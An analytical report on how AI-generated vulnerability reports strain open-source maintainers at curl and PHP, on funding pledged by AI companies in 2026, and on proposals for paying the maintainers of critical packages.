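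The break didn't last, and about ten new reports arrived each day over a weekend in mid-October and the days that followed. Curl decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public from 26 October. Stenberg (2026) accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this won't reduce the work per report and will give attackers a little more time, but he hopes it will let more people share the work. Some people have told him to ignore AI-written reports. He answers in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that most are accurate, and that some maintainers have contracts with customers to provide secure releases.

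### When a bug arrives labelled as a vulnerability

On 5 November Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects for security flaws, sent curl 45 reports at once. Curl had asked to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the results:

| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

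Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The one incorrect report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg considers the reports high-quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Curl had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

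The label matters because curl has to assess every suspected vulnerability promptly. In September the security company Aisle sent curl a list of 160 problems that it had classed as ordinary bugs, many with patches. Curl's developers chose which to fix, in any order and with no deadline, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026*. They had merged at least 166 bug fixes from all sources in 23 days. Much of the work that AI-found bugs create for maintainers therefore depends on how carefully the sender classifies them.

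Many of the new findings also matter less to users. AI models try strange combinations of curl's options that no real program is likely to use, whereas human users usually report problems they have run into. But AI also finds serious flaws. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced an early release to fix curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. Anthropic found the flaw, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*.

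### A fault in PHP's memory handling

The programming language PHP may run up to 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical vulnerabilities that could let an attacker take control of a server. They had seen the first signs of one vulnerability two years earlier.

In 2024 the security company Quarkslab carried out PHP's first external security audit in years, paid for by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. While fixing one of the problems Quarkslab reported, a PHP Foundation developer noticed signs of a memory-handling fault in PHP. The team thought it might be exploitable but found no concrete way to exploit it, and turned to other problems that were clearly harmful. The foundation describes this in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026).

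PHP's security team developed several competing fixes, but each had a serious drawback. A given fix might break existing programs, create a new way to overload servers, or force changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The team decided by consensus and feared choosing wrongly. The few developers who knew that part of PHP well had many other duties, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the fault. Work stopped and restarted repeatedly over months.

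Calif, another security company, began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. On 11 August one of its researchers showed that an attacker could use the fault to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. The security company Wiz sent a further report on 24 August, and OpenAI another on 18 September.

From 11 August, the fault was the top priority for everyone working on security at the foundation. Several people worked on it full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the catalogue numbers of the two vulnerabilities began circulating online. The project released the fixes on 21 October, ten weeks after Calif's report.

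Government websites across Europe went offline while their operators installed the update. Cloudflare reported millions of attempted attacks. Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's executive director, told Reuters that the foundation had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws before they became public or had successfully attacked updated sites (*PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says*, The Kathmandu Post, 2026).

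Barron was the foundation's only full-time employee. The foundation also had 14 contractors, mostly part-time, and an unpaid board, and it relied on donations and grants. The security team, a separate group of volunteers and foundation-funded developers, was also handling many other reports. According to Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, the team published 15 vulnerabilities from 1 July to mid-October and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, about seven for every published vulnerability. More reports were still waiting.

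### What money could have bought

The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames both the security team's decision process and its lack of resources. Its admission about the decision process is more convincing because it was asking for sponsors in the same post and so had an incentive to blame a shortage of money.

More funding in 2024 could have paid someone to keep investigating whether the fault was dangerous. Within two weeks of starting its audit, Calif showed that it was dangerous, though presumably with much better AI tools than anyone had in 2024. Funding could also have paid developers to test each proposed fix with the most widely used extensions, and freed the few experts on that part of PHP from some of their other work.

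A new developer would not have made the team agree, and might have written yet another fix for them to argue about. The security team is now moving to majority decisions and encouraging compromise, which costs almost nothing.

It's hard to say how much each cause contributed, because several things changed at nearly the same time. The foundation set up a new security team in May 2026 and added developers in July and September, and the August reports removed any doubt that the fault was serious. The foundation says that without its funding it could not have had several people working on the fix full time. That is surely true of the last ten weeks, but for the two years before that, the lack of proof and the consensus rule look at least as important as funding. Speaking more generally, Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project has said that grants alone won't solve the problems AI tools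 are causing security teams, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*.

The public money was still useful, because the audit led a developer to the fault. But the agency had paid only for an audit, and the security team had to decide what to do about an uncertain danger that needed a difficult redesign.

### Sorting, checking and patching

Maintainers of both projects also use AI. PHP's security team has access to Daybreak Red, an OpenAI system restricted to approved defenders. It traces a report's demonstration through PHP's code to check whether the claimed harm is real. It also groups reports of the same underlying fault, which helps when several organisations find one flaw within weeks of each other. A person still tries to reproduce every problem, sets its severity and writes or reviews the patch. Daubois says ruling out a nonexistent crash described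 in raw AI output takes as long as confirming a real bug.

At curl, scans by Aisle and two other AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months. The project also uses AI, in addition to human reviewers, to comment on proposed changes before maintainers merge them. Stenberg says the code would be worse without these AI reviews. Catching a bug at this stage avoids the need for an advisory and patches for older versions.

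AI-written patches vary in quality. Some patches in Anthropic's 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Google says its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025 (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). That count doesn't measure how much time maintainers spent reviewing the fixes.

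AI is also bringing curl new contributors. In 2026 the project will merge code from more people, and more first-time authors, than in any previous year, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*. He thinks AI gives many of them the help and confidence they need to contribute. This is some evidence against Afroz and colleagues' fear that projects will lose their future maintainers, although having a first change merged doesn't mean someone will go on to maintain part of a project.

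The newcomers also need Stenberg's time. In October, he complained in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that some contributors were pasting in long AI-generated explanations and didn't seem to understand their own changes. Curl now allows each person only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

### Ninety-nine checked reports

Companies that scan open-source code can check their findings before reporting them. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried this in a pilot called Codename MDASH, which Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

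A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a suggested fix. They spent an average of about two days on each project, according to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems and released 14 of the fixes. ImageMagick's maintainer said the checked reports made the work much more efficient, and that it normally takes 30 minutes to an hour just to read and understand a security report. At that rate, reading even 2,000 raw findings would have taken at least 1,000 hours, compared with 50 to 100 hours for the 99.

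The checking seems to have taken fairly little time. If "two days" means one researcher's time, it took about an hour per report. If all seven researchers spent two days on every project, it took about seven hours per report, or twelve hours per problem fixed so far. Neither estimate includes the time spent running the scans or removing duplicates.

A Netty maintainer told the pilot team that the bottleneck is now fixing flaws rather than finding them, since fixes depend on maintainers' limited time. Stenberg, however, says that curl's fixes are usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. The difference is probably that Microsoft's researchers had already done most of the checking in the pilot, which is the slow part at curl.

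The pilot's results are promising but preliminary. Its organisers chose six well-known projects that a GitHub fund already supported, and the pilot had no comparison group that received unchecked reports. Most of the fixes had not reached users by mid-November.

### Which tasks became cheaper

The table is a rough judgement based mainly on curl, PHP and the pilot. None of them has published hours for each task.

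| Task | Time for each one | Number to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Much less | Many more |
| Drafting a patch | Less when the AI's version is nearly right | Many more |
| Recognising duplicate reports | Less with AI help | More |
| Judging whether a report matters | About the same, or more | Many more |
| Reviewing outsiders' code | Little changed | A few more in 2025, many more at curl by late 2026 |
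| Writing advisories and updating old versions | Little changed | Many more |
| Choosing between fixes with different drawbacks | Little changed | Little changed |

Each fix has probably become cheaper at well-run projects, especially if the cost of finding the flaw is included. Security work as a whole has become more expensive because there is much more of it. Some of the increase is a backlog, since AI is finding bugs that have been in the code for years. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, expects the discoveries to slow eventually, but on 5 December curl had 19 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release and had just postponed 25 new findings from Anthropic.

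Projects could produce better data by recording the hours people spend judging, fixing and releasing each change, its severity, and whether they used an AI-written patch. Stenberg says he works at least 50 hours a week on curl and that no one counts them. Even a month of timekeeping at a few dozen projects, repeated each year, would show whether AI is reducing the time per fix or mainly increasing the number of fixes. The results should separate serious flaws from trivial ones, because a project could lower its average time per fix by fixing hundreds of trivial bugs.

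Researchers could also track hours to test whether pilots like Microsoft's reduce the total work or only move it. They could send checked reports to some projects and raw reports to others, then add up the time spent by maintainers and checkers in each group. If the total is no lower with checked reports, the method has moved work from maintainers to paid staff at a company that can afford it, which many maintainers would still welcome.

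## New money from AI companies and other users, and what grants achieve

AI companies began paying for some of this checking and repair in 2026. They have promised cash, time from security staff, and credits that a project can spend only on the donor's own AI models or cloud servers. Most of the promised support is credits, which, unlike cash, can't pay a maintainer's wages.

### Who has promised what

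The largest cash grant came in March. Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI together gave $12.5 million to two groups inside the Linux Foundation, according to The Linux Foundation's *Linux Foundation Announces $12.5 Million in Grant Funding from Leading Organizations* (2026). The groups are Alpha-Omega, which makes grants for open-source security, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), where companies and projects work on security together. The money is meant to help maintainers sort and fix the growing number of flaws that AI finds.

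In January 2026, Anthropic agreed to give the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years for the security of Python and PyPI and for the foundation's core work. Willison (2026) called this "outstanding news" in *13th January 2026*, especially because the foundation had withdrawn an application for a US National Science Foundation grant the previous October. In April, the Apache Software Foundation (2026), home of the Apache web server and Log4j, announced another $1.5 million from Anthropic for its infrastructure, security and community.

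The Apache gift is part of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its Claude Mythos models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to the project. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $1.5 million of the donations is for Apache and $2.5 million is for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. The $2.5 million is probably Anthropic's share of the March grant rather than new money. AWS reports its own share as $2.5 million, and equal shares from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft (which owns GitHub) and OpenAI would add up to the grant's $12.5 million.

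Apache's figures should be read with similar care. The Apache Software Foundation is trying to raise $10 million for a responsible AI programme lasting at least three years. It has counted Anthropic's $1.5 million towards this, along with $250,000 from Alpha-Omega, which the AI companies also fund.

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund gives maintainers three weeks of security training. Each project in the spring 2026 round was also to get $10,000, a subscription to GitHub's coding assistant and $100,000 of credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud. In *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, GitHub announced another $5.5 million "in Azure credits and funding" but didn't say how much of it was cash. If the extra money is split the same way, it will cover about 50 projects and include only $500,000 in cash.

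In September the OpenJS Foundation launched a Security Stewardship Program for Node.js and other JavaScript projects. Companies that join pay at least $100,000 a year. Half goes to people who find flaws and half to maintainers who fix them. The first two partners are the security companies Aikido and Socket, and Socket contributes in kind.

OpenAI's main contribution beyond the March grant is Patch the Planet, the programme under which the security company Calif audited PHP. OpenAI has also put $160,000 into sponsorships and offered $1 million worth of access to Codex. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund consists entirely of Claude credits, according to SecurityWeek, and Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants.

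| Payer | Recipient | Period | Cash | Credits and staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and cloud companies jointly | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | From March 2026 | $12.5 million | |
| Anthropic | Python Software Foundation | Two years from January 2026 | $1.5 million | |
| Anthropic | Apache Software Foundation | From April 2026 | $1.5 million | |
| GitHub | Projects in its security fund | From March 2026 | About $500,000 (estimate) | About $5 million (estimate) |
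| OpenAI | Various projects | Varies | $160,000 | $1 million, plus audits |
| Aikido and Socket | OpenJS Foundation | Yearly from September 2026 | About $100,000 a year (estimate) | Socket's help in kind |
| Anthropic | Glasswing participants | From April 2026 | | Up to $100 million |
| Anthropic | Organisations that help maintainers | From August 2026 | | $35 million |

The cash totals about $16.3 million, counting one year of the OpenJS programme. The credits total about $141 million at list price, nearly nine times as much. Maintainers will get only part of the credits, because $100 million of them also covers Glasswing participants such as Apple and JPMorganChase, which can use the models on their own software.

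Some much larger sums are hardly donations. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes five industry projects announced between May and July. One of them, IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, has $5 billion in funding. It serves Red Hat's business customers, whose package versions are at risk. Other users benefit if Red Hat sends its fixes back to the original projects, but the money doesn't pay those projects' maintainers.

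### Donations after the PHP flaws

There is little sign so far that the PHP flaws of October 2026 brought in large new sums. By late that month, the PHP Foundation had received $50,000 from the security company Chainguard and $12,000 from another new donor, according to its donations page, Open Collective's *PHP Foundation*. Sentry announced its increase to $1 million on the day PHP released the fixes, so it must have decided on the sum earlier. On 9 November, OpenSSF (2026) welcomed new members and expanded its AI security resources, which may help PHP indirectly.

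PHP's most important new funder, the Linux Foundation, had arrived before the crisis. The PHP Foundation received $730,534 in total in 2025, according to *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* (Bergmann, 2026). A quarter of that, $183,500, has come from the Linux Foundation since June. This is presumably Alpha-Omega money, since Alpha-Omega pays for security engineers in the PHP community. The PHP Foundation's largest organisational donors are Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, and JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and none of the top ten is an AI company. AI companies' money therefore seems to reach PHP through a shared fund, which decides how much PHP gets.

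Package registries have had more success in asking for money. In September, *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026) reported new funding commitments after OpenSSF called current funding models inadequate for the registries' rising infrastructure and security costs. Paying for the registries' servers helps everyone, but it doesn't give package maintainers any more time.

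### How many maintainers the cash could employ

If a full-time maintainer costs $150,000 a year, including taxes and overheads, the $16.3 million would pay for about 108 people for one year or 54 for two. Boysel and colleagues assumed a worldwide average of $45 an hour, which comes to $86,400 for a year's work. At that rate, the money would pay for 94 people for two years. If Anthropic's $2.5 million is separate from the March grant, the two-year estimate at $150,000 would rise from 54 to 63.

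Spread over two years, the cash is about 0.1% of the estimated $7.7 billion that organisations contribute to open source each year. Divided equally among the 730 Python packages in Tsakpinis and colleagues' simulation, it would give each a single payment of about $22,000 and leave nothing for Linux, PHP or JavaScript.

These figures are upper limits, because the donors also want the money to pay for tools, audits and training. The clearest example of grants paying wages is Alpha-Omega's scheme for placing security engineers with open-source communities. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* ("security engineers in residence") lists 26 of them in 11 places, including Rust, PHP, Perl, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. At $150,000 each, they would cost $3.9 million a year if they all worked full time. The March grant alone could pay them for about three years if Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF spent it on nothing else.

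Fifty or a hundred well-placed people could still make a large difference, because many critical projects have only one or two maintainers. Adding even one engineer made a noticeable difference at the PHP Foundation. But the sum is far too small to replace volunteers and company engineers across open source.

### Finding, fixing and ordinary upkeep

Most of the new money is for security. Only Anthropic's gifts to the Python and Apache foundations can clearly be spent on general maintenance, and together they make up less than a fifth of the total. A maintainer who needs a month to make a package work with the next version of Python would struggle to get funding for that work from any of the other programmes.

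Security donors have moved towards funding fixes for vulnerabilities. In *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026) write that Google wants to move "beyond vulnerability discovery to actually deploying fixes". The shift makes sense because Glasswing's models found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month, faster than they could be patched (TNW, 2026). Anthropic's August fund will pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, for scanning and patching processes that other projects can copy, and for designs that prevent whole classes of attack.

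Alpha-Omega's engineers look for flaws, check other people's reports, help write fixes and coordinate releases. At the Rust Foundation, one of them scans more than 200 of the most important packages and repairs confirmed flaws with the packages' owners. The FreeBSD project uses AI to find flaws, but people write every patch by hand. Alpha-Omega projects that the 26 engineers will have "validated, triaged or remediated" about 7,300 findings in six months, or about 11 a week for each engineer. The projection comes from two-week surveys of the engineers themselves. Quickly dismissing a bad report counts as one finding, just as finishing a repair does, so the total doesn't show how many flaws the money fixed.

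Some security grants pay for what most programmers would call maintenance. With Alpha-Omega's support in 2025, the FreeBSD Foundation moved its operating system from OpenSSL 3.0 to version 3.5, which will receive fixes until 2030. Companies rarely pay for this kind of slow compatibility work, but it qualified for a security grant because old encryption code is a security risk.

The OpenJS programme divides its money less convincingly. Half of each contribution will reward people who find flaws, which will encourage them to send more reports to the maintainers who share the other half. The foundation argues that flaws stay undiscovered if nobody rewards the people who look for them, but this argument is weaker than it was a few years ago. Reports to curl became more numerous and more accurate after it stopped paying for them, and finding flaws is the task that AI has made easiest. Node.js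 had also recently ended its own bug bounty.

Credits are most useful for scanning, removing duplicates and drafting patches, but their value depends heavily on the tool and who is using it. Earlier in 2026, the PHP Foundation worked with Alpha-Omega to scan PHP with Claude Mythos. The scan apparently didn't reveal the full danger of PHP's memory fault, which became clear through later reports from other companies. Even after a perfect scan, someone would still have had to choose between the competing fixes.

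Very little of the money is certain to recur. OpenJS asks for yearly contributions, the Python gift ends after two years, and Alpha-Omega's engineers started in May on six-month contracts, which have been renewed once. Apache has announced less than a fifth of its $10 million target. AWS, Google and Microsoft had, however, supported Alpha-Omega for four years before the March grant, and by then it had made over 70 grants worth more than $20 million. But engineers who learn a complicated codebase are most useful in their second and third years, and six-month contracts are a poor way to keep them that long.

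### Why AI companies are paying

All the donors acknowledge that they build on open-source software. AWS describes it as the foundation of its cloud services, and the Apache Software Foundation's Sally Khudairi says that "AI runs on open infrastructure". Companies this large can benefit enough from extra maintenance to justify paying for it, even when others use the software without contributing. But Amazon and Google depended on open source just as heavily ten years ago, so dependence doesn't explain why the new money came in 2026.

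The better explanation for the timing is that the companies' own models are creating much of the work for maintainers. According to AWS's announcement, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source projects. OpenSSL's team told Poireault that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds complained in May that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. If attackers exploit a flaw that an AI company's model found and nobody had time to fix, the company will get some of the blame.

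Stormy Peters of AWS said in the March announcement that "the same advanced models creating these challenges can also solve them". OpenAI's head of security stressed the importance of listening to maintainers, and Anthropic's head of security described the grant as part of ensuring that more powerful AI arrives safely.

The grants also help donors sell their products. Banks told Chainguard that they could now find flaws with AI models but weren't equipped to fix them. A company selling such models has a more attractive product if someone else can fix the flaws they find. Several paragraphs of AWS's post about the grant are about its paid AI services, and Anthropic announced its $35 million fund together with the release of Mythos 5 in its Claude Security product. Credits cost the donor less than their list price and get maintainers used to the donor's tools. OpenJS openly offers its partners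 joint marketing and calls a mention beside Node.js's security work "a meaningful and specific form of credibility".

Critics have mostly complained about the size of the gifts and who receives them. Preset, a software company, wrote on its blog that Anthropic's donation to Apache "landed with a thud in open source circles", and not only because of the amount. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, welcomed the money but argued that large donations tend to go to well-established foundations while smaller projects that matter just as much struggle. This criticism fits the Python and Apache gifts. It fits Alpha-Omega less well, since Perl and Erlang are not fashionable. But while Alpha-Omega gives a small package an engineer's help with its flaws, the package's maintainer may still earn nothing.

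In the Linux Foundation's announcement of the grant, Greg Kroah-Hartman said that grants alone won't solve the problem, but that OpenSSF had the resources to help overworked maintainers with their reports. His point was that projects need people and tools as well as money, though his remark about grants can also sound like criticism.

Maintainers who get useful help have little reason to care why a company gave it, except that its motives affect how long the money will last. Companies will probably keep paying while flaws found by AI are embarrassing or get in the way of sales. Those reasons will weaken once the backlog of old flaws shrinks, but the software will still need maintenance.

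### What sponsorship does to developers' work

It is hard to tell whether funding improves maintenance, because funders tend to choose projects that are already doing well. The programmes' own results don't settle the question. Drupal, a system for building websites, published 256 security advisories from June to October 2026, more than in the previous 30 months combined. Engineers paid by Alpha-Omega helped its volunteer security team handle the surge, but AI tools caused it, and there was no similar unfunded project to compare Drupal with. GitHub reports that the 138 projects in its fund have published 191 new vulnerabilities and dealt with over 600 leaked passwords and keys. A project may publish more vulnerabilities because it has become more careful or because its code was bad.

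Academic studies of GitHub Sponsors have a similar problem, since active developers attract sponsors. Publicity also attracts them. Hiltz and Ghaleb cite a study by Fan and colleagues in which mentions on Twitter could lead to more sponsorship. A developer who releases something exciting may therefore work harder, get more attention and gain sponsors at the same time, even if the money has no effect. Researchers can't easily check whether the work, the attention or the sponsorship came first, because GitHub doesn't provide past sponsor counts and one-off gifts soon disappear from a developer's public total.

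Conti, Gupta, Guzman and Roche (2023) used a stronger design in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, following developers from before GitHub Sponsors began in 2019 and comparing how the activity of different groups changed. Developers who signed up to receive sponsorship produced more afterwards, although signing up pays nothing by itself. Those who then received money started fewer new projects for a long time, however much they got. They also did less community work, but their coding effort did not fall. The economists judged the programme's overall effect on output to be positive, but suggested that payment may have weakened the motives that had led people to work for free.

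These results are better for upkeep than they sound. A sponsor who depends on an old library may be glad if its maintainer stops launching new projects and keeps working on the library. The decline in community work is more worrying, because maintainers find their successors by answering questions and helping newcomers.

The sums were also small. GitHub Sponsors has paid an average of about $1,400 per recipient since it began, which might make a hobby feel like an obligation but can't replace a job. Studies of such payments therefore don't show what would happen if a maintainer got a salary. Overney and colleagues (2020) found no consistent rise in development from donations, but their research has the same limitation because a project can't buy many hours of work with a few hundred dollars.

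Salaries could cause a different problem in a team made up mostly of volunteers, who may be less willing to fix bugs in their free time if a colleague is paid to do it. But the paid colleague may instead take over the tedious work and make volunteering more pleasant. Drupal and PHP both now have funded staff working beside volunteers, so they could find out which happens by tracking how many volunteers stay active and what they choose to work on.

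A lottery would be the most reliable way to measure what grants achieve. If a fund has 100 suitable applicants and money for 50, it could draw the winners at random and compare the two groups after a year or two. Useful measures would include how long projects take to fix serious flaws and how many active volunteers they have. Some losing projects would surely find money elsewhere, but the comparison would still be much fairer than one between projects chosen and rejected by a committee.

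### Which packages existing schemes reach

Tsakpinis and colleagues used a simulation of PyPI to ask which packages would matter most if support worked perfectly. In the simulation, support raises a package's maintenance score to 10 and neglect lowers it to 0. A package with a score of 9 and 1,000 dependants therefore has only 1,000 points to gain from support but 9,000 to lose from neglect.

They compared their own choice of 730 packages with those that three existing schemes supported in February 2026.

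| Selection | Packages | Share of possible gain | Share of possible loss | Packages with one maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 730 | 80.0% | 82.2% | 42.6% |
| Tidelift | 277 | 22.7% | 38.7% | 36.5% |
| Ecosyste.ms | 97 | 25.9% | 38.0% | 23.7% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 27.9% | 36.7% | 26.2% |

Ecosyste.ms reaches about as much of the modelled impact with 97 packages as GitHub Sponsors does with more than 20,000. The difference in package numbers is partly because the researchers counted a package under GitHub Sponsors if its owner had ever received a sponsorship. Still, the result suggests that a fund that looks at dependencies can reach important packages far more efficiently than individual sponsors who follow their own preferences.

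The model's selection was bound to look best because the researchers used the same measure to choose and score the packages. It was also much larger than the Tidelift and Ecosyste.ms selections. Comparing the model's top 97 packages with the 97 in the Ecosyste.ms selection would have been a fairer test.

All three existing schemes cover a larger share of the possible loss than of the possible gain, so they lean towards packages that are already active. Funders may be overlooking neglected packages, or the packages they cover may be active because someone is paying for them. A single snapshot isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

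Tsakpinis and colleagues note that their model doesn't establish what effect real support would have. The maintenance score rises with recent activity, so a small, finished library that needs no work can score 0. A funder who paid maintainers according to this score would encourage unnecessary activity.

The choice of measure also changes who gets the money. When the researchers picked 730 packages with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, 305 of them were not on the model's list. The PageRank list covered less of the possible gain (69.7%) but slightly more of the possible loss (84.6%). A funder trying to revive neglected packages would therefore do better with the model's list, while one mainly worried about a collapse would do at least as well with PageRank.

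## Who should pay: sponsors, AI platforms or governments

Proposals for funding critical open-source packages range from company donations to taxes. The European Union has also passed a law that makes manufacturers responsible for the open-source components in the products they sell. The table compares these approaches using the same questions for each.

| Approach | Who pays | How the money is divided | Are free riders reached? | Easiest way to game it | Who gains control |
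|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company giving | Willing companies | Each company decides | No | Publicising small gifts | Large sponsors |
| Sharing AI revenue | AI companies and their subscribers | Measured use | Only users of paid agents | Fake installs | AI companies |
| Endowment | Mostly individual donors | A scoring formula | No | Fitting a project to the formula | The board and paying members |
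| Registry charges | Heavy commercial downloaders | Mainly to the registries' own costs | Only those who download directly | Splitting downloads between accounts | Registry operators |
| Paid licences | Companies using the component | Each project keeps its fees | Yes, if they comply | Staying on the last free version | The copyright holder |
| Public grants | Taxpayers | Officials or expert reviewers | Yes, within one country | Writing what reviewers like | Governments |
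| Legal duties | Manufacturers | No automatic payment | Manufacturers only | Paperwork without repairs | Regulators |

### Appeals to companies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published Quintin's (2026) *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* two days after PHP released its urgent fixes. Quintin argued that a few volunteers maintain this software in their free time and that corporations should contribute both money and people. PHP also has some paid contractors. Goodtech's *Failles générées par l'IA*, a French article about the appeal, reported 13,000 vulnerabilities found with AI in a single month. According to Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, the PHP Foundation wants the companies that run on PHP to fund its security.

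Whether money or engineers would help a project more depends on who already works on it. PHP's part-time contractors could work more hours as soon as someone paid for the time, while an engineer lent by a company might need a year to learn how PHP handles memory. A project with one exhausted maintainer may benefit more from a second person than from a grant.

Security scares bring in money for a while. After the Heartbleed bug was found in OpenSSL, about a dozen companies, including Google and Microsoft, promised at least $3.9 million over three years for projects such as OpenSSL. But the donors had funded the component that had already failed, and Log4j's developers were still working on it in their spare time when the Log4Shell vulnerability was discovered in 2021.

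The main weakness of appeals is that they reach companies already inclined to give. A company that ignored PHP before October still has the same reason to let others pay. The Open Source Pledge aims to make giving worthwhile through public recognition, but none of the largest technology companies has joined.

Community work fell among the sponsored developers in Conti and colleagues' study, which suggests that payment can also discourage volunteers. A sponsor can limit this effect by paying for work that volunteers rarely enjoy, such as adapting security fixes for old versions.

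Large sponsors may also want a say in a project's direction. *Silicon Valley's open wallet for open source* (2026) cites a public dispute in the Ruby community that involved a major sponsor. Dividing the cost among many companies would give each one less influence, but also less reason to pay, because influence is much of what contributors get in return.

### A share of AI subscriptions

Koren and colleagues propose a "Spotify" model, in which AI companies would share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how much agents use each package. AI platforms already record tokens, tool calls and package downloads, so the economists think audited counts of package use would be cheap to produce and would reveal little about users.

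Koren and colleagues measure the loss to maintainers with a "vibe discount", ρ, the fraction of a direct user's value that disappears when that person uses an agent instead. They say revenue sharing would move ρ towards zero, but how far depends on how much revenue the platforms share. If 10 million people paid $20 a month for coding agents and the platforms set aside 1%, the pool would be $24 million a year, or $2.40 per subscriber. That is more than the $16.3 million in cash that AI companies and other donors promised in 2026, and it would arrive every year. Nobody knows whether $2.40 is close to 84% of a direct user's value, which is what each AI-mediated user must bring in, in the model, for developers to start as many projects as before.

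Whitacre had earlier proposed that cloud companies add a line for open source to their invoices. He discussed the idea with a couple of candidates and concluded that the "coordination and will" the economists call for are hard to achieve. The first AI company to share its revenue would have higher expenses than its rivals, which would still get the same packages free. Whitacre also notes that musicians don't love Spotify, and he quotes Hashimoto, who doubts that funding can ever reach a level people accept as enough "unless it is forced, taxed."

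Even an agreement among all the AI companies would miss some users, because people who run downloadable models on their own computers pay no subscription.

The way AI companies pay for open-source software would affect how often their agents use it. If a company owed a fee for every package its agent installed, it would save money whenever the agent wrote its own code instead. Charging a fixed share of revenue would avoid this problem, because the company would pay the same amount whatever its agents installed.

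The most serious objection to revenue sharing is that maintainers would depend on a few AI companies whose agents pick the packages and whose records determine the payments. Prisma, for example, would have lost income when Claude switched from Prisma to Drizzle. Outside audits and payments averaged over several years would reduce this risk. Maintainers already depend on these companies' goodwill. The seven donors in The Linux Foundation's March announcement belong to five corporate groups, and any of them can stop giving. A long contract for a fixed share of revenue would be harder to abandon than a grant.

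### Dividing a million dollars

A hypothetical example shows how much the method of dividing the pool matters. Suppose the platforms have $1 million a year to divide among three packages. The first draws charts, and programmers choose it by name. The second compresses data. Other packages include a copy of it in their own code, so it runs almost everywhere but registries record few downloads. The third converts dates, and a few companies' automated tests download it every few minutes.

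The pool's managers could use either of two rules:

payment by downloads = pool × package's downloads ÷ total downloads

payment by criticality = pool × projects that would break without the package ÷ sum of that number over all packages

| Package | Downloads a year | Payment by downloads | Projects that would break | Payment by criticality | Upkeep nobody yet pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
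| Charts | 30 million | $300,000 | 150,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Compression | 10 million | $100,000 | 800,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Dates | 60 million | $600,000 | 50,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

Paying by downloads gives the date converter 60 times the money it needs and the compression library only half. Paying by criticality covers all three packages, but it gives the compression library four times the cost of its unpaid upkeep, since a vital package may still need only one maintainer.

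The managers could instead pay only for the missing upkeep. That would cost $310,000 and leave $690,000 for other packages. But maintainers would have a reason to exaggerate their costs, and a project that found a sponsor would lose its payment.

Downloads are the easiest measure to fake. If the date converter's owner wrote a script that downloaded it another 60 million times, its share would rise from 60% to 75%, or $750,000, and the compression library's payment would fall to $62,500. Criticality is harder to fake, but the owner could still have an agent create 200,000 throwaway projects that depend on the converter, which would raise its payment from $50,000 to about $208,000.

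A scheme called tea planned to reward open-source developers in cryptocurrency, based partly on how many packages depended on theirs. In November 2025, Amazon's security researchers reported more than 150,000 packages on npm that people had published to farm tea's tokens.

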